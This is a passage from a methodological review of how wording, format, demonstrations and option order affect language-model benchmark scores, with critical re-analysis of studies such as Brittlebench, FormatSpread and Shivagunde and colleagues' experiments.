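The gap exists partly because the two papers divide different variances. Romanou and colleagues divide the variance of individual results, in which every flip counts in full. Messing divides the variance of an average over 200 questions and four prompts, in which most flips cancel. But this difference can't explain the whole gap. Even if the entire 2.7% came from flips on particular questions, undoing the averaging over four prompts would multiply it by four, to 10.8, compared with 80 for the questions. The prompt share would still be only about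 12%.

The rest of the gap probably comes mainly from differences in the prompts and models. Messing's four prompts all kept the same task, content and answer format, whereas Brittlebench adds typos and rows of quotation marks. Messing's models averaged about 85%, and Brittlebench includes weaker ones whose answers may be easier to change. Run-to-run noise also inflates the Brittlebench figure by an unknown amount.

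Messing's paper shows how much the choice of prompts matters. A fifth MMLU prompt left out the instruction to answer with a letter, so many responses ran too long and the software cut them off. Messing excluded this prompt because it changed the answer format. Including it and marking the cut-off responses as wrong would have raised the prompt terms' share of the variance from 2.7% to 70%.

The other main example in Messing's paper is AILuminate, a safety test in which language models judge whether other models' responses are acceptable. The prompts that varied were the instructions to the judges. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average rating, and the wording of the prompt for less than 0.5%. The effect of wording also depended on the judge. This interaction accounted for another 12.4% of the variance, so a wording that made one judge stricter could make another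 more lenient. An experiment with a single judge would have attributed that variation to the prompt. There were only three judges, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the terms involving judges still made up 68% to 83% of the variance when Messing dropped any one judge.

*Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of chance directly by running each of ten prompts 100 times on each of 12 models. The prompts asked for uses for a plastic bottle. Software rated the originality of each idea from 1 to 5 and counted the ideas in each response.

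| Source of variance | Average originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Model–prompt interaction | 12.1% | 10.8% |
| Repeated runs | 10.6% | 33.7% |

The 36.4% reflects more than sensitivity to wording, because five of the ten prompts were deliberate strategies that change what the model is trying to do, such as telling it that it was the most creative person on the planet or asking it to avoid generic ideas. Four others made minor changes to the baseline prompt's phrasing, format or order of information, or added spelling errors, and their originality scores were about the same as the baseline's. If Haase and colleagues had used only the baseline and the minor variations, the prompt share would presumably have been much smaller.

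Differences between repeated runs accounted for a third of the variance in the number of ideas. With only one run per prompt, this variation would have been mixed in with the effects of prompts and models. The share is lower for originality, partly because each response's score is already an average over all its ideas, sometimes more than 100.

Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, analyse the variance in a different quantity, the squared gap between a model's rating of a mathematics lesson transcript and a measure of how much the teacher's pupils had learned. Across 16 models, the choice of model and prompting strategy together accounted for only 15% of this variance. Because the figure concerns errors in predicting learning, it gives little indication of how often a prompt change would alter a rating.

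Before comparing two prompt shares, a reader therefore needs to know which variance each is a share of, which prompts it covers, and whether the experimenters repeated their runs.

### How far apart equally good prompts can look

The range between the best and worst variants is the most common way to report sensitivity, and it is especially vulnerable to chance on small tests. Take 50 items and 25 variants, and suppose that every answer has a 35% chance of being right, drawn afresh for each item and each variant. No variant is better than any other. The standard deviation of a variant's score is

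√(0.35 × 0.65 / 50) = 0.067, or 6.7 points

The highest and lowest of 25 independent draws from a normal distribution differ by about 3.93 standard deviations on average, or about 27 points here. The best variant would score about 48% on average, and the worst about 22%.

Habba and colleagues found a range of 20% to 50% for GPT-4o-mini on GPQA-Diamond, using a test of about this size. In the calculation, the range has a standard deviation of about 5 points, so a range of 30 points would not be unusual. The published range alone therefore doesn't show that any of the prompts was better than the others.

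This calculation assumes that every item is equally uncertain, which maximizes the spread expected from chance. Real tests contain items that a model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong, and these add almost nothing to the spread. If a model always gets 10 of the 50 items right, always gets 25 wrong and gets the other 15 right half the time, its average accuracy is still 35%. But the standard deviation of a variant's score falls to 3.9 points, and the expected range falls to about 15.

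There is some evidence that GPQA-Diamond is like this for GPT-4o-mini. Meincke and colleagues asked it each question 100 times with their standard prompt. It answered about 30% of the questions correctly every time, and about 39% correctly at least 51 times, so it was always right on most of the questions it usually got right. These runs all used one prompt, and answers might flip more often when the wording changes too. Still, the results suggest that chance alone would produce a range smaller than 27 points, and that some of the 30 points in Habba and colleagues' experiment may be real.

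The range also grows with the number of variants, even if all are equally good. It is about 2.1 standard deviations for 4 variants, 3.9 for 25 and 5.0 for 100. A range over four prompts, such as Karmakar and Chatterjee's, is therefore not comparable with a range over 25.

An experimenter can test whether chance explains the range of accuracies across the 25 variants, and this requires no new model calls. The experimenter randomly shuffles each item's 25 results among the variants, which keeps the item's number of correct results fixed, then recalculates the 25 accuracies and their range. Repeating this a few thousand times shows what ranges to expect if no variant is better overall. If the observed range is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, chance is an unlikely explanation.

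Running the best and worst variants several more times on the same 50 items shows how much of the gap between them came from run-to-run noise. Only the new runs should count in this comparison, because the experimenter picked those two variants for their extreme scores in the first run. If the gap disappears, it was mostly noise. If it remains, the best variant does work better on those 50 items, but its advantage may be limited to them, just as "Please" and "I order you to" each worked better on particular questions for GPT-4o.

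To find out whether the advantage is general, the experimenter has to test the best variant on items that were not used to choose it. GPQA-Diamond has 198 questions, so an experiment on 50 of them leaves 148. In the calculation above, the best of 25 equally good variants beats the average by about 13 points on the first 50 items, but its expected advantage on the other 148 is zero. A real advantage of 13 points would be about 2.4 times the standard error of a difference between two variants on 148 items, and pairing the results by item would usually reduce that standard error.

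## What changes to instructions and demonstrations do

Early experiments on instructions and demonstrations gave results that were hard to reconcile. In some, models did about as well with irrelevant instructions or wrongly labelled demonstrations as with correct ones. In others, reordering the same demonstrations could lower a model's score from excellent to no better than guessing.

### The early disagreement

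Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, wrote more than 30 templates for textual entailment, the task of deciding whether one text follows from another. In a proper template, the question was whether the first text justified the second. An irrelevant template had a remark about fish stock between the two texts, and a misleading one had a question about whether the text was grammatically correct. The models ranged from ALBERT (235 million parameters) to GPT-3 (175 billion). Once the models had some examples to learn from, irrelevant templates worked as well as proper ones. With no examples, the instruction-tuned model T0++ scored 78% with both a proper question and the grammar question.

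Two features of the design make this less surprising. Every model except GPT-3 was trained on the examples, so it could learn the task from them regardless of the template's wording. The software also chose between "yes" and "no" by comparing their probabilities, so no model could be marked wrong for the form of its answer. Changing the answer words lowered accuracy much more than changing the template did. When ALBERT had to answer "no" for entailment and "yes" otherwise, its median accuracy after 32 examples was 22.2 points lower. *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (2023) uses the same set-up to compare models with people, because the original argument depends on the assumption that a person would do much better with a proper instruction than with the others.

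In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave six models, including GPT-3, prompts with 16 demonstrations each and replaced the correct labels with random ones from the task's list. Across 26 classification and multiple-choice data sets, performance usually fell by no more than 5 points. They concluded that demonstrations help mainly by showing the possible labels, the kind of text to expect and the layout.

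In a task with two labels, though, about half of the random labels are correct by luck. When Min and colleagues made every label wrong, GPT-J lost nearly 10 points on classification, although it still did better than with no demonstrations. Some of their models scored close to chance on many classification datasets even with correct labels, so wrong labels could hardly lower their scores. In *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022), Kim and colleagues re-examined these experiments and found that wrong labels did affect performance in some settings. Lauziere and colleagues' false sums made a correct answer less likely for both of their models, which is further evidence that correctness can matter.

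In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) changed only the order of the demonstrations. Some orders gave results near the best then known, and others near chance. This happened with models of all sizes, including the largest then available, and an order that worked well for one model did not carry over to another.

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, traced much of this instability to bias towards particular answers, such as those near the end of the prompt or those common in the training text. They replaced the item being classified with a meaningless one, such as "N/A", and used the resulting probabilities to correct for the bias. Suppose the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.7 and "negative" 0.3 for "N/A", and 0.6 and 0.4 for a real review. Dividing each probability for the review by its value for "N/A"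 gives 0.86 for "positive" and 1.33 for "negative", so the corrected answer is "negative". This calibration raised the average accuracy of GPT-3 and GPT-2 by up to 30 percentage points.

Answer bias can also explain how wrong labels could do little harm on average while reordering the demonstrations could do a lot. A model might learn the list of labels from its demonstrations, mostly ignore which label goes with which text, and favour whichever label came last.

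In 2024, Mizrahi and colleagues tested paraphrased instructions rather than irrelevant ones. Rewording the instructions changed both the models' scores and their ranking, so a comparison based on one wording could favour the wrong model. The researchers suggest averaging scores over many prompts to measure robustness, and comparing models by their best prompts when building a product.

### Ten models, ten data sets

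Shivagunde and colleagues tried to resolve these contradictions by adding and corrupting several components in one experiment. They tested ten models, from GPT2-xl (1.5 billion parameters) to Llama-2-70B, on 100 items from each of ten data sets. Eight of these were classification tasks, and the other two required answers to trivia questions or mathematics problems. The full prompt had a task instruction, four demonstrations, and an inline instruction after every input, such as "Which emotion is expressed in this tweet?".

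The table gives average scores for two base models. Only four of the ten models, including OPT-30B, have published scores for prompts without demonstrations.

| Prompt | OPT-30B | Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Item alone | 4.4 | – |
| Item and both instructions | 2.7 | – |
| Item and demonstrations | 38.3 | 49.1 |
| Full prompt | 45.6 | 64.5 |
| Full prompt, instructions replaced by random words | 40.5 | 48.2 |
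| Full prompt, demonstration inputs replaced by unrelated sentences | 44.6 | 50.5 |
| Full prompt, labels replaced by random words | 3.4 | 1.2 |
| Full prompt without labels | 0.5 | – |

Demonstrations had by far the largest effect, adding 34 points for OPT-30B. Instructions added another 7 points for OPT-30B and 15 for Llama-2-70B, but they didn't help OPT-30B without demonstrations. Wrong labels from the correct list lowered scores by 0 to 6 points for nine of the models, much as Min and colleagues had found, but by 18.6 points for Llama-2-70B.

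Shivagunde and colleagues also conclude that adding instructions helps even when they consist of random words. The evidence is uneven. OPT-30B scored 2.2 points higher with random words added than with demonstrations alone, but each score comes from only 1,000 items and has a standard error of about 1.5 points. Llama-2-70B did slightly worse with the random words. GPT2-xl gained 12 points, which is too large a difference to be chance. The words may have marked where the answer goes for that model, since only the inline instruction separates an input from its label in these prompts, and any fixed string in that position would do the same.

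Their finding that larger models depend more on the meaning of the prompt also needs careful interpretation. Replacing the instructions with random words lowered Llama-2-70B's score by 16.3 points and GPT2-xl's by only 0.3. But GPT2-xl averaged just 47% on the classification tasks with the full prompt, compared with about 41% for picking labels at random, so its score had little room to fall.

### Learning the task or the form of the answer

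The item alone scored 4.4 because of how Shivagunde and colleagues marked the answers. On classification tasks, their software cut the output at the first full stop and counted it as correct only if the text before it matched the label exactly. "Sadness." would pass, but "The tweet expresses sadness." would fail. Each demonstration ended with a label and a full stop, so it showed the model the form of answer the software accepted.

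We can estimate how much learning the labels might matter by calculating what random guessing would score. Five of the eight classification sets have two labels, and the others have three, four and six, with items split about equally among the labels. Picking at random from each set's labels would average 40.6% on these eight sets, and would still average 32.5% over all ten if it scored zero on the other two. Learning which words to answer with could therefore account for as much as 28 of the 34 points that demonstrations added for OPT-30B.

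Scores with random-word labels were near zero for a similar reason. The software still compared each output with the original label, so a model that copied the labels in its demonstrations would score zero. Min and colleagues also used random English words as labels, but they ranked a fixed set of answers by probability, and models used in the ordinary way lost only 5 to 16 points. OPT-30B-IML-MAX, an instruction-tuned version of OPT-30B, still scored 46.5 with random-word labels, perhaps because it took the proper labels from the task instruction.

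*ZeroTuning* (2025) describes the same problem in models classifying film reviews. Without demonstrations, the models sometimes answered "neutral" when only "positive" and "negative" were allowed, and demonstrations helped by making the expected answers clear. One could separate answer form from task knowledge in the experiment by Shivagunde and colleagues by rerunning the item-alone prompts and ranking only the permitted labels. If OPT-30B then scored close to 38, its demonstrations had mostly taught it the form of the answer.

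The form of the prompt can't explain all of the results. Llama-2-70B averaged 54% on the classification tasks with demonstrations alone and 72% with the full prompt, both well above 40.6%. Replacing the instructions with random words lowered the score to about 52%, so this model was using the meaning of the instructions.

### Lost repetition or a mismatch

Shivagunde and colleagues also conclude that repeated text improves performance. They removed the inline instruction from one demonstration after another, but always kept the copy after the test item.

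| Where the inline instruction appears | OPT-30B | Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Four demonstrations and the item | 45.6 | 64.5 |
| Three demonstrations and the item | 45.8 | 64.6 |
| Two demonstrations and the item | 43.7 | 62.7 |
| One demonstration and the item | 45.7 | 62.0 |
| The item only | 21.4 | 35.1 |
| Nowhere | 40.9 | 55.9 |

The scores barely change until the last copy of the inline instruction is removed from the demonstrations, and then they drop sharply. The paper attributes this drop to the loss of repetition. But the prompt in the bottom row, which has no inline instruction and so no repetition, scores about 20 points higher than the prompt with a single copy. It scores higher on nine of the ten models. The exception is OPT-30B-IML-MAX, which scores 59.0 with a single copy and 55.1 with none.

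A mismatch between the demonstrations and the item is a better explanation. With the inline instruction only at the end, the last part of the prompt looks like this:

```
I am just feeling cranky and blue.
Anger

I feel so nervous for them. Which emotion is expressed in this tweet?
```

In the demonstration, the label directly follows the tweet, but in the item a question comes between the tweet and the place for the label, and nothing earlier in the prompt shows what should follow a question. One demonstration that contains the question is enough to show this, which fits the full recovery with a single copy of the question.

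On AG News, a set of news articles with four topics, the mismatch seems to have changed the form of Llama-2-70B's answers. The model scored 61% with no inline instruction, 84% with an instruction in a single demonstration, and 1% with an instruction only after the item. Guessing would have given 25%, so in the last case the model must usually have written something other than the four labels.

Repetition could still have its own effect. An experimenter could test for this by putting the inline instruction twice after the item and nowhere else. The score should recover if repetition helps and stay low if the mismatch is the problem.

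### Changing only the instruction in newer models

*Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, from July 2026, tested five sizes of Qwen3.5, a family of instruction-tuned models, with three wordings of an ordinary instruction and three of a reversed one. On multiple-choice questions, the reversed instruction was to choose an incorrect option. The table shows the results for ARC-Challenge. The last column covers only questions the model got right with the ordinary instruction. Each ± figure is a standard deviation over the three wordings.

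| Model | Accuracy with the ordinary instruction | Still chose the correct option when told not to |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 65.0% ± 0.3 | 79.8% ± 13.9 |
| 2B | 80.3% ± 0.1 | 92.1% ± 4.1 |
| 4B | 91.7% ± 0.3 | 36.1% ± 28.2 |
| 9B | 94.5% ± 0.1 | 20.1% ± 15.2 |
| 27B | 97.5% ± 0.1 | 0.5% ± 0.4 |

Rewording the ordinary instruction made almost no difference at any model size. The two smallest models mostly ignored the reversed instruction, while the largest almost always followed it. The 27B model therefore behaves differently from T0++ in Webson and Pavlick's experiment, where a misleading instruction often made no difference.

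The 4B and 9B models are stable when an ordinary instruction is reworded, but unstable when the reversed instruction is. They would do what an ordinary instruction requires even without it, since the prompt also contains a question, four options and a request for one letter. The reversed instruction is the only part of the prompt that calls for a wrong answer, so its wording matters more. The paper's results therefore don't show that wording is unimportant when an instruction contains information found nowhere else in the prompt.

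The scoring method matters here too. On the multiple-choice questions, the software compared only the probabilities of the four letters, so badly formed answers were impossible. On arithmetic problems, the models wrote their answers freely, and rewording sometimes had large effects. For example, the 9B model averaged 80% on one set of problems, with a standard deviation of 21.5 points across the three ordinary wordings. Since accuracy can't exceed 100%, the model must have scored below 60% with at least one wording.

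The size of an effect can depend on wording even when its direction does not. In *AfriSyCo*, Awuni, Gyening and Owusu (2026) tested seven open-weight models of 8 to 12 billion parameters on questions in six African languages. After a model answered correctly, a follow-up message either suggested a wrong option as a possibility or stated that it was correct. Stating that it was correct made the models choose it more often, by 42.5 points with one set of phrases, 28.5 with another and 20.1 with a third. An experiment that used only the first set could have reported an effect about twice as large as one that used only the third.

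### Individual words within an instruction

Gohari Sadr, Madhusudan and Emami (2025), in *Think or Step-by-Step?*, looked for the words that matter most in general-purpose instructions such as "Let's think step-by-step". They tested GPT-4o mini, GPT-3.5-turbo, Llama-2-70B-chat and Mixtral-8x7B. Their measure, the ZIP score, works like this for classification tasks:

1. Take one word in the instruction and produce variants that replace it with a synonym, replace it with a related word, or delete it.
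2. Discard variants that are ungrammatical or too far from the original in meaning, which leaves about nine per word.
3. Run the original and the variants on 150 items.
4. Calculate the percentage of cases in which a variant gives a different answer from the original.

One test of the ZIP score used 20 instructions written to have an obvious key word, such as "green" in "Say the word green". For GPT-4o mini, the ZIP score identified the key word in 90% of them, compared with 60% for LIME, an older method that deletes words at random.

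When GPT-4o mini was given the instruction "Let's think step-by-step", the most important word was "step-by-step" on two sets of mathematics problems and "think" on a set of common-sense questions. The importance scores were 28.4 on AQUA-RAT (algebra problems), 5.8 on GSM8K and 3.8 on the common-sense questions. The model's accuracy on these tasks was 68%, 92% and 97% respectively, so Gohari Sadr and colleagues infer that instructions have more effect on harder tasks.

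Chance could produce much of this pattern. The models ran at a temperature of 0.5, so their answers could change even when the prompt didn't, and this happens more often on questions that are hard for the model. The researchers reran the original prompt to test whether each word had a significant effect, but the ZIP score doesn't subtract this random variation. In a longer instruction that ends "to be sure we have the right answer", the three highest-scoring words on AQUA-RAT were "answer" (27.7), "sure" (27.6) and "right" (26.4). Scores this high and this similar suggest that most of each score is random variation.

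The ZIP score also combines sensitivity, measured by replacing a word with synonyms, and contribution, measured by deleting it. It counts gains and losses alike. When the researchers deleted "step-by-step" from "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step", GPT-4o mini's accuracy improved. A word with a high ZIP score therefore affects the answers but may not improve them.

In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) looked for words associated with stable results. They took 12,000 instructions, had a model write ten variants of each, ran them all on Qwen-plus, and had another model score the responses from 1 to 100. Instructions with high average scores also tended to have scores that varied less between variants. Technical terms and explicit directions, such as "compare and contrast", were more common in instructions whose scores were both high and stable.

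Part of this relationship is unavoidable, because scores that average close to 100 have little room to vary. The kind of task may also matter more than the words, since an instruction containing "algorithm" is probably more definite than a request for a story. Xie and colleagues did test an intervention, a program that adds technical terms and explicit directions, and variation in code generation fell by 40.7%. But some of their suggested rewrites change the task. "Compare and contrast X using bullet points" is a narrower request than "Tell me about X", and responses to a narrower request would be more alike anyway.

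### How many demonstrations newer models need

For many recent models, demonstrations add little on familiar tasks. *FewMMBench* (2026) tested models that accept images as well as text, with zero, four and eight demonstrations. Instruction-tuned models such as Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Phi-4-Multimodal gained very little and sometimes did slightly worse. Base models gained much more, in some cases over 10 points. Neither kind improved consistently when the number of demonstrations rose from four to eight. Min and colleagues similarly found that scores hardly rose beyond eight.

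*Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) reports a similar pattern in school and competition mathematics. Worked examples written by stronger models generally beat the standard eight, but strong recent models usually did as well with no examples. Qwen2.5-72B was a partial exception, because six examples written by another Qwen model raised its score on the competition problems.

Demonstrations can also lower accuracy. *From Harm to Help* (2025) gave reasoning models, including several trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, long worked solutions to related problems. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, one demonstration lowered accuracy by roughly 6 to 16 points, and three lowered it by up to 35. On GPQA-Diamond, the losses were 1 to 5 points with one demonstration and 4 to 8 with three. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so the smallest drops amount to about two problems, but a 35-point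 drop is about ten. Unfamiliar style is an unlikely cause for the models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, since the demonstrations were in the style of those outputs.

The models could probably do, or at least recognise, all these tasks without examples. An unfamiliar task gives a different result. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) tested GPT-6.1-Terra, Gemini-3.8-Flash and Qwen3.7-Plus on small networks whose points were named after fruit. The models had to work out which fruit came two steps to the right, without writing out any reasoning. The stronger models improved substantially with more demonstrations, and GPT-6.1-Terra passed 80% accuracy with 32.

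The instruction in that experiment listed the permitted answers and asked for exactly one, so the models didn't need the demonstrations to learn the form of the answer. When the researchers shuffled the information about the network in the final item, accuracy was clearly lower, so the models were not just using the demonstrations to rule out some of the fruit. Demonstrations can therefore still teach current models a task they don't already know.

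### The order and position of demonstrations

*Order Matters* (2025) separates the effects of choosing and ordering demonstrations by running several sets in several orders each. The spread of scores within one set, averaged over the sets, measures the effect of order. If one set scores 60% and 70% in two orders, and another scores 62% and 72%, choosing the better set gains 2 points and the better order gains 10. The paper finds that good examples often give poor results in a bad order, and that no order is reliably good across tasks and models, which agrees with Lu and colleagues' 2021 findings.

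In *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, Cobbina and Zhou (2025) moved a block of five demonstrations to the start or end of either the system message or the user's message, keeping the same demonstrations in the same order. Because the text stays the same, this changes only the prompt's format. They tested ten open-weight models from the Qwen, Llama 3, Mistral and Cohere families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on eight tasks.

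Averaged over the models, the start of the system message was the best position for the demonstrations on the four data sets shown, and on MMLU placing them there scored 18 points higher than using no demonstrations. The end of the user's message was usually the worst position, since it puts five solved examples between the question and the model's answer. Position generally affected larger models less. On one entailment task, moving the demonstrations from the start of the user's message to the start of the system message changed over 20% of the answers for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and under 10% for the 70-billion-parameter version.

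The best position varied by model, however. On ARC, the start of the system message was best for the smaller models, but the end of the user's message was slightly better for the largest Qwen model. The paper also gives the largest effect on accuracy as 6 points in one place, 20 in another and 50 in a third. On summarisation tasks, the share of answers that changed was often near 100%, but this is hard to interpret. An answer counted as changed if its similarity to the reference summary moved by more than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, which slightly different phrasing could easily cause.

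## What changes to format and instance content do

Small changes to a prompt's layout can change a model's score as much as moving five demonstrations to another part of the prompt. Controlled testing of such changes began largely with FormatSpread, a program that Sclar and colleagues built for their 2023 paper. It estimates the range of a model's accuracy when only the format changes.

### How FormatSpread works

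FormatSpread starts from a task's original format and varies its separators, spacing, capitalization and option markers using Sclar and colleagues' grammar. It keeps the demonstrations and their order the same.

These choices combine into far too many formats to test in full. Even a sample of 320 formats would take 320,000 model calls on 1,000 items. The program therefore treats the formats like a row of slot machines with unknown payouts, and works within a fixed budget of calls:

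1. Give every format the same range of plausible accuracies, centred on the accuracy of the original format.
2. Draw one value at random from each format's range, and select the format with the highest draw.
3. Run that format on a small batch of new items, and narrow its range to fit the results.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until half the budget is gone.
5. Spend the other half looking for the worst format in the same way, starting from the results so far.

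Statisticians call this Thompson sampling. A format with few results still has a wide range, so the program sometimes draws an extreme value for it and tests it again. A format with consistently middling results soon stops receiving calls. With 320 formats and 51,200 calls, the program's estimate of the spread (best accuracy minus worst) came within 1 point of the true figure, compared with within 4 points when the calls were divided equally among the formats.

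### Where the 76-point spread comes from

The paper's best-known result is a spread of 76 points, from LLaMA-2-13B, a 2023 model, with a few-shot prompt. This is an extreme case among 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. With ten random formats per task, the median spread across models and numbers of demonstrations was 7.5 points, which is still more than chance would produce. If a model answered 1,000 items by tossing a coin, ten equally good formats would have a spread of about 5 points on average, and real answers are less random than coin tosses.

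A wider search finds larger extremes. With 320 formats and one demonstration, LLaMA-2-70B had a median spread of 17.1 points and a maximum of 87.6. GPT-3.5 had a median of 6.4 and a maximum of 56.2.

Sometimes a single edit changed accuracy greatly. When the task was to sort passages into four types of stereotype, accuracy was 4.3% with a colon after the labels "passage" and "answer", and 82.6% with a space instead. Random guessing would give 25%, so 4.3% probably means that the model gave nearly every passage the same uncommon label. These figures come from ranking the permitted answers by probability. When Sclar and colleagues instead scored the text that the model wrote, the colon format did better, at 61.2% against 33.2%, so which format looked better depended partly on the scoring rule.

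It was also hard to predict which formats would do well. Sclar and colleagues took chains of three formats, each one edit away from the last, and checked whether accuracy rose or fell steadily along the chain. It did in about 33% of chains, which is what a random order would give. Experimenters therefore can't expect to reach a good format by improving it one edit at a time. They also can't safely choose a format on one model and use it on another. In the three pairs of models compared, the better of two formats on one model was also better on the other only 56% to 61% of the time, when chance would give 50%.

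### Templates that also change the labels

*Mind Your Format* (Voronov, Wolf and Ryabinin, 2024) also varied the wording around the content. Its templates for film reviews could introduce the answer with "output:" or "sentiment:", or put it in a sentence such as "It was positive." These changes are broader than FormatSpread's because some of the labels hint at the task.

They tested 21 models on four classification data sets. With two demonstrations, Llama 2 70B averaged 83% on the film reviews, with a standard deviation of 14 points across templates and sets of demonstrations. With some templates, strong models did no better than guessing. Zhao and colleagues' calibration method, which corrects for a model's bias towards certain answers, raised the average to 88%, but the standard deviation was still 13 points.

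Voronov and colleagues then listed each model's ten best templates out of 30 and compared the lists for each pair of models. They measured overlap as the number of templates in both lists divided by the number in either. It exceeded 0.5 for only a few pairs, so most pairs had fewer than seven templates in common. Two random lists of ten would share three or four, for an overlap of about 0.2. When the researchers kept the model and changed the method of choosing an answer, the average overlap was between 0.23 and 0.54, depending on the data set and the methods. The low end is close to chance, so in those cases the best templates for one method are almost no help in predicting the best for the other.

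Their remedy is to run each item through several templates and average the label probabilities. With five templates, Llama 2 70B's score on the film reviews rose from 83% to 95%, and the standard deviation fell from 14 points to 1. Using five templates requires five times as many model calls.

### Format effects in later models

Later models can be just as sensitive. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed only the character separating the demonstrations, trying 30 punctuation marks and symbols. MMLU scores varied by 18 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 24 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29 for Gemma-2-9B. A larger Llama model was no more stable than the 8B model.

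GPT-4o had the largest spread, at 46 points, much of it due to one character. Its accuracy averaged 69% over all 30 characters, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points, but was only 33% when a question mark separated the demonstrations. Going by those figures, the question mark accounts for about 60% of the variance, and without it the standard deviation would be under 6 points.

Su and colleagues also found that models were more stable when the prompt stated which character separates the examples. Qwen2.5-7B gained 14 points on MMLU from this. A plausible reason is that an unusual separator makes it unclear where an example ends, and naming the separator would fix that. When the prompt didn't name the separator, line breaks and exclamation marks worked well.

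Other tests have found very small effects. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) covers seven models that answer questions about images. The accuracy of one of them, Gemma-3, stayed between 76.6% and 78.1% across 16 combinations of option label and punctuation. Coverage was 100% throughout, which suggests that the software could match every answer to an option. This may partly explain the small effect, because *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) found that differences in accuracy depended strongly on whether software could read the answers. That study tested four instruction-tuned models with five ways of requesting an output format.

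### Option order and option labels

The order of options in a multiple-choice question is also arbitrary. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023), in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, found that changing this order affected both GPT-4 and the older InstructGPT on five test sets.

Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024), in *When Benchmarks are Targets*, ranked 11 models on MMLU and found that small changes to the benchmark could move a model by up to eight places on the leaderboard. Eight places was the largest move under any of three changes: replacing the option letters with rare symbols, putting every correct answer in the same position, and using a different scoring method. People sometimes attribute this result to shuffling the options, which was not one of the three changes.

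They tested shuffling the answer options separately, on 300 questions from three subjects. They first had to edit some questions by hand, since an option such as "All of the above" makes no sense at the top of the list. Five of the 11 models changed rank. Yi-6B lost 8.3 points and fell from third to ninth. Chance could explain several of the smaller moves, because only about 6 points separated the models in third to eighth place before the shuffle, and a score on 300 questions has a standard error of nearly 3 points.

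The experiment that fixed the correct answer's position used all 14,042 MMLU questions and is much stronger evidence. Llama-2-7B scored 41.8% on the original test, 66.4% when the correct answer was always A, and 23.4% when it was always D. The model evidently chose A far too often. Its average over the four positions was 39.1%, close to the original score, so a test with balanced positions largely hides the bias. Yi-34B was steadier, ranging from 66.2% to 78.1%. By contrast, the ranking barely changed after some small edits to the prompt's wording, such as leaving the subject's name out of the instruction or ending with "Correct Answer:" instead of "Answer:".

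*There Is No Neutral Harness* (Parupudi, 2026) compared the effects of option order, prompt format and scoring method on twelve more recent open-weight models, including four from Google's Gemma 4 family. The models answered 3,679 multiple-choice questions under 26 set-ups. The largest Gemma 4 model scored from 31% to 89%, depending on the set-up.

That range reflects more than the effect of format. Under the standard set-up, the 12 models averaged 75%. The share of questions they got right under every version averaged 60% for option order, 40% for prompt format and 31% for scoring method. Option order therefore mattered least, even though it had six versions. Scoring method mattered most, but changing it also changed the task, because in two of the set-ups the software compared the probabilities of the answer texts, apparently without showing the model the list of options.

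Four of the 12 models came first under at least one set-up. Two of them did so only once each, by one question and by three, so the competition for first place was mainly between the other two. Parupudi also argues that the ranking of neighbouring models depends on unstable questions, because neighbours tie on the questions that both answer consistently. But this test almost guarantees a tie, because two models can differ on such a question only if one gets it right under all 26 set-ups and the other gets it wrong under all 26, which will be rare for models of similar ability.

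### Losses by type of change in Brittlebench

Brittlebench compares several kinds of change on the same models and questions. The table shows the accuracy losses, in percentage points, that Romanou and colleagues report in the October 2026 version, averaged over six multiple-choice test sets without demonstrations.

| Model | Original accuracy | Word-level noise | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
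|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 74.0% | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.5% | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.5% | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 66.4% | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.5% | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Padding means five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the text. Added context is a persona, an emotional appeal or an explanatory rewording.

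Each figure is the loss from the most harmful change in its group, not the average loss. For Claude Opus 4.5, the worst kind of word-level noise caused a loss of 6.5 points, but the average over all six kinds was 3.2. The other groups have only three kinds of change each, so word-level noise is more likely to include an especially harmful one. Even if all the changes were equally harmful, chance would make the worst of six look slightly worse than the worst of three.

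The group figures may also not show which change was responsible. Quotation marks lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by 21.6 points, while spaces and line breaks each lowered it by fewer than 4. When the prompt included demonstrations, the model scored 10.7% with quotation marks. Guessing would score over 20%, so the model must often have failed to answer in the form the software required.

GPT-5 is the exception to the rule that paraphrase does little harm. Ten quite different changes, including a persona, merged words and extra spaces around punctuation, each lowered its score by between 3.6 and 5.7 points, while padding lowered it by less than 1 point. Such similar losses from unrelated edits are odd, and could come from a difference between batches of runs instead of a separate weakness for each edit. Rerunning the original prompt alongside the altered ones would show whether they do.

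### Rankings and pairs of changes

Romanou and colleagues also ranked the six open-weight models on each test set before and after each change. The order changed in 63% of cases. Any change in order counts, even a swap between two nearly tied models, and there is no comparison figure for how often the order changes when the same prompts are run again.

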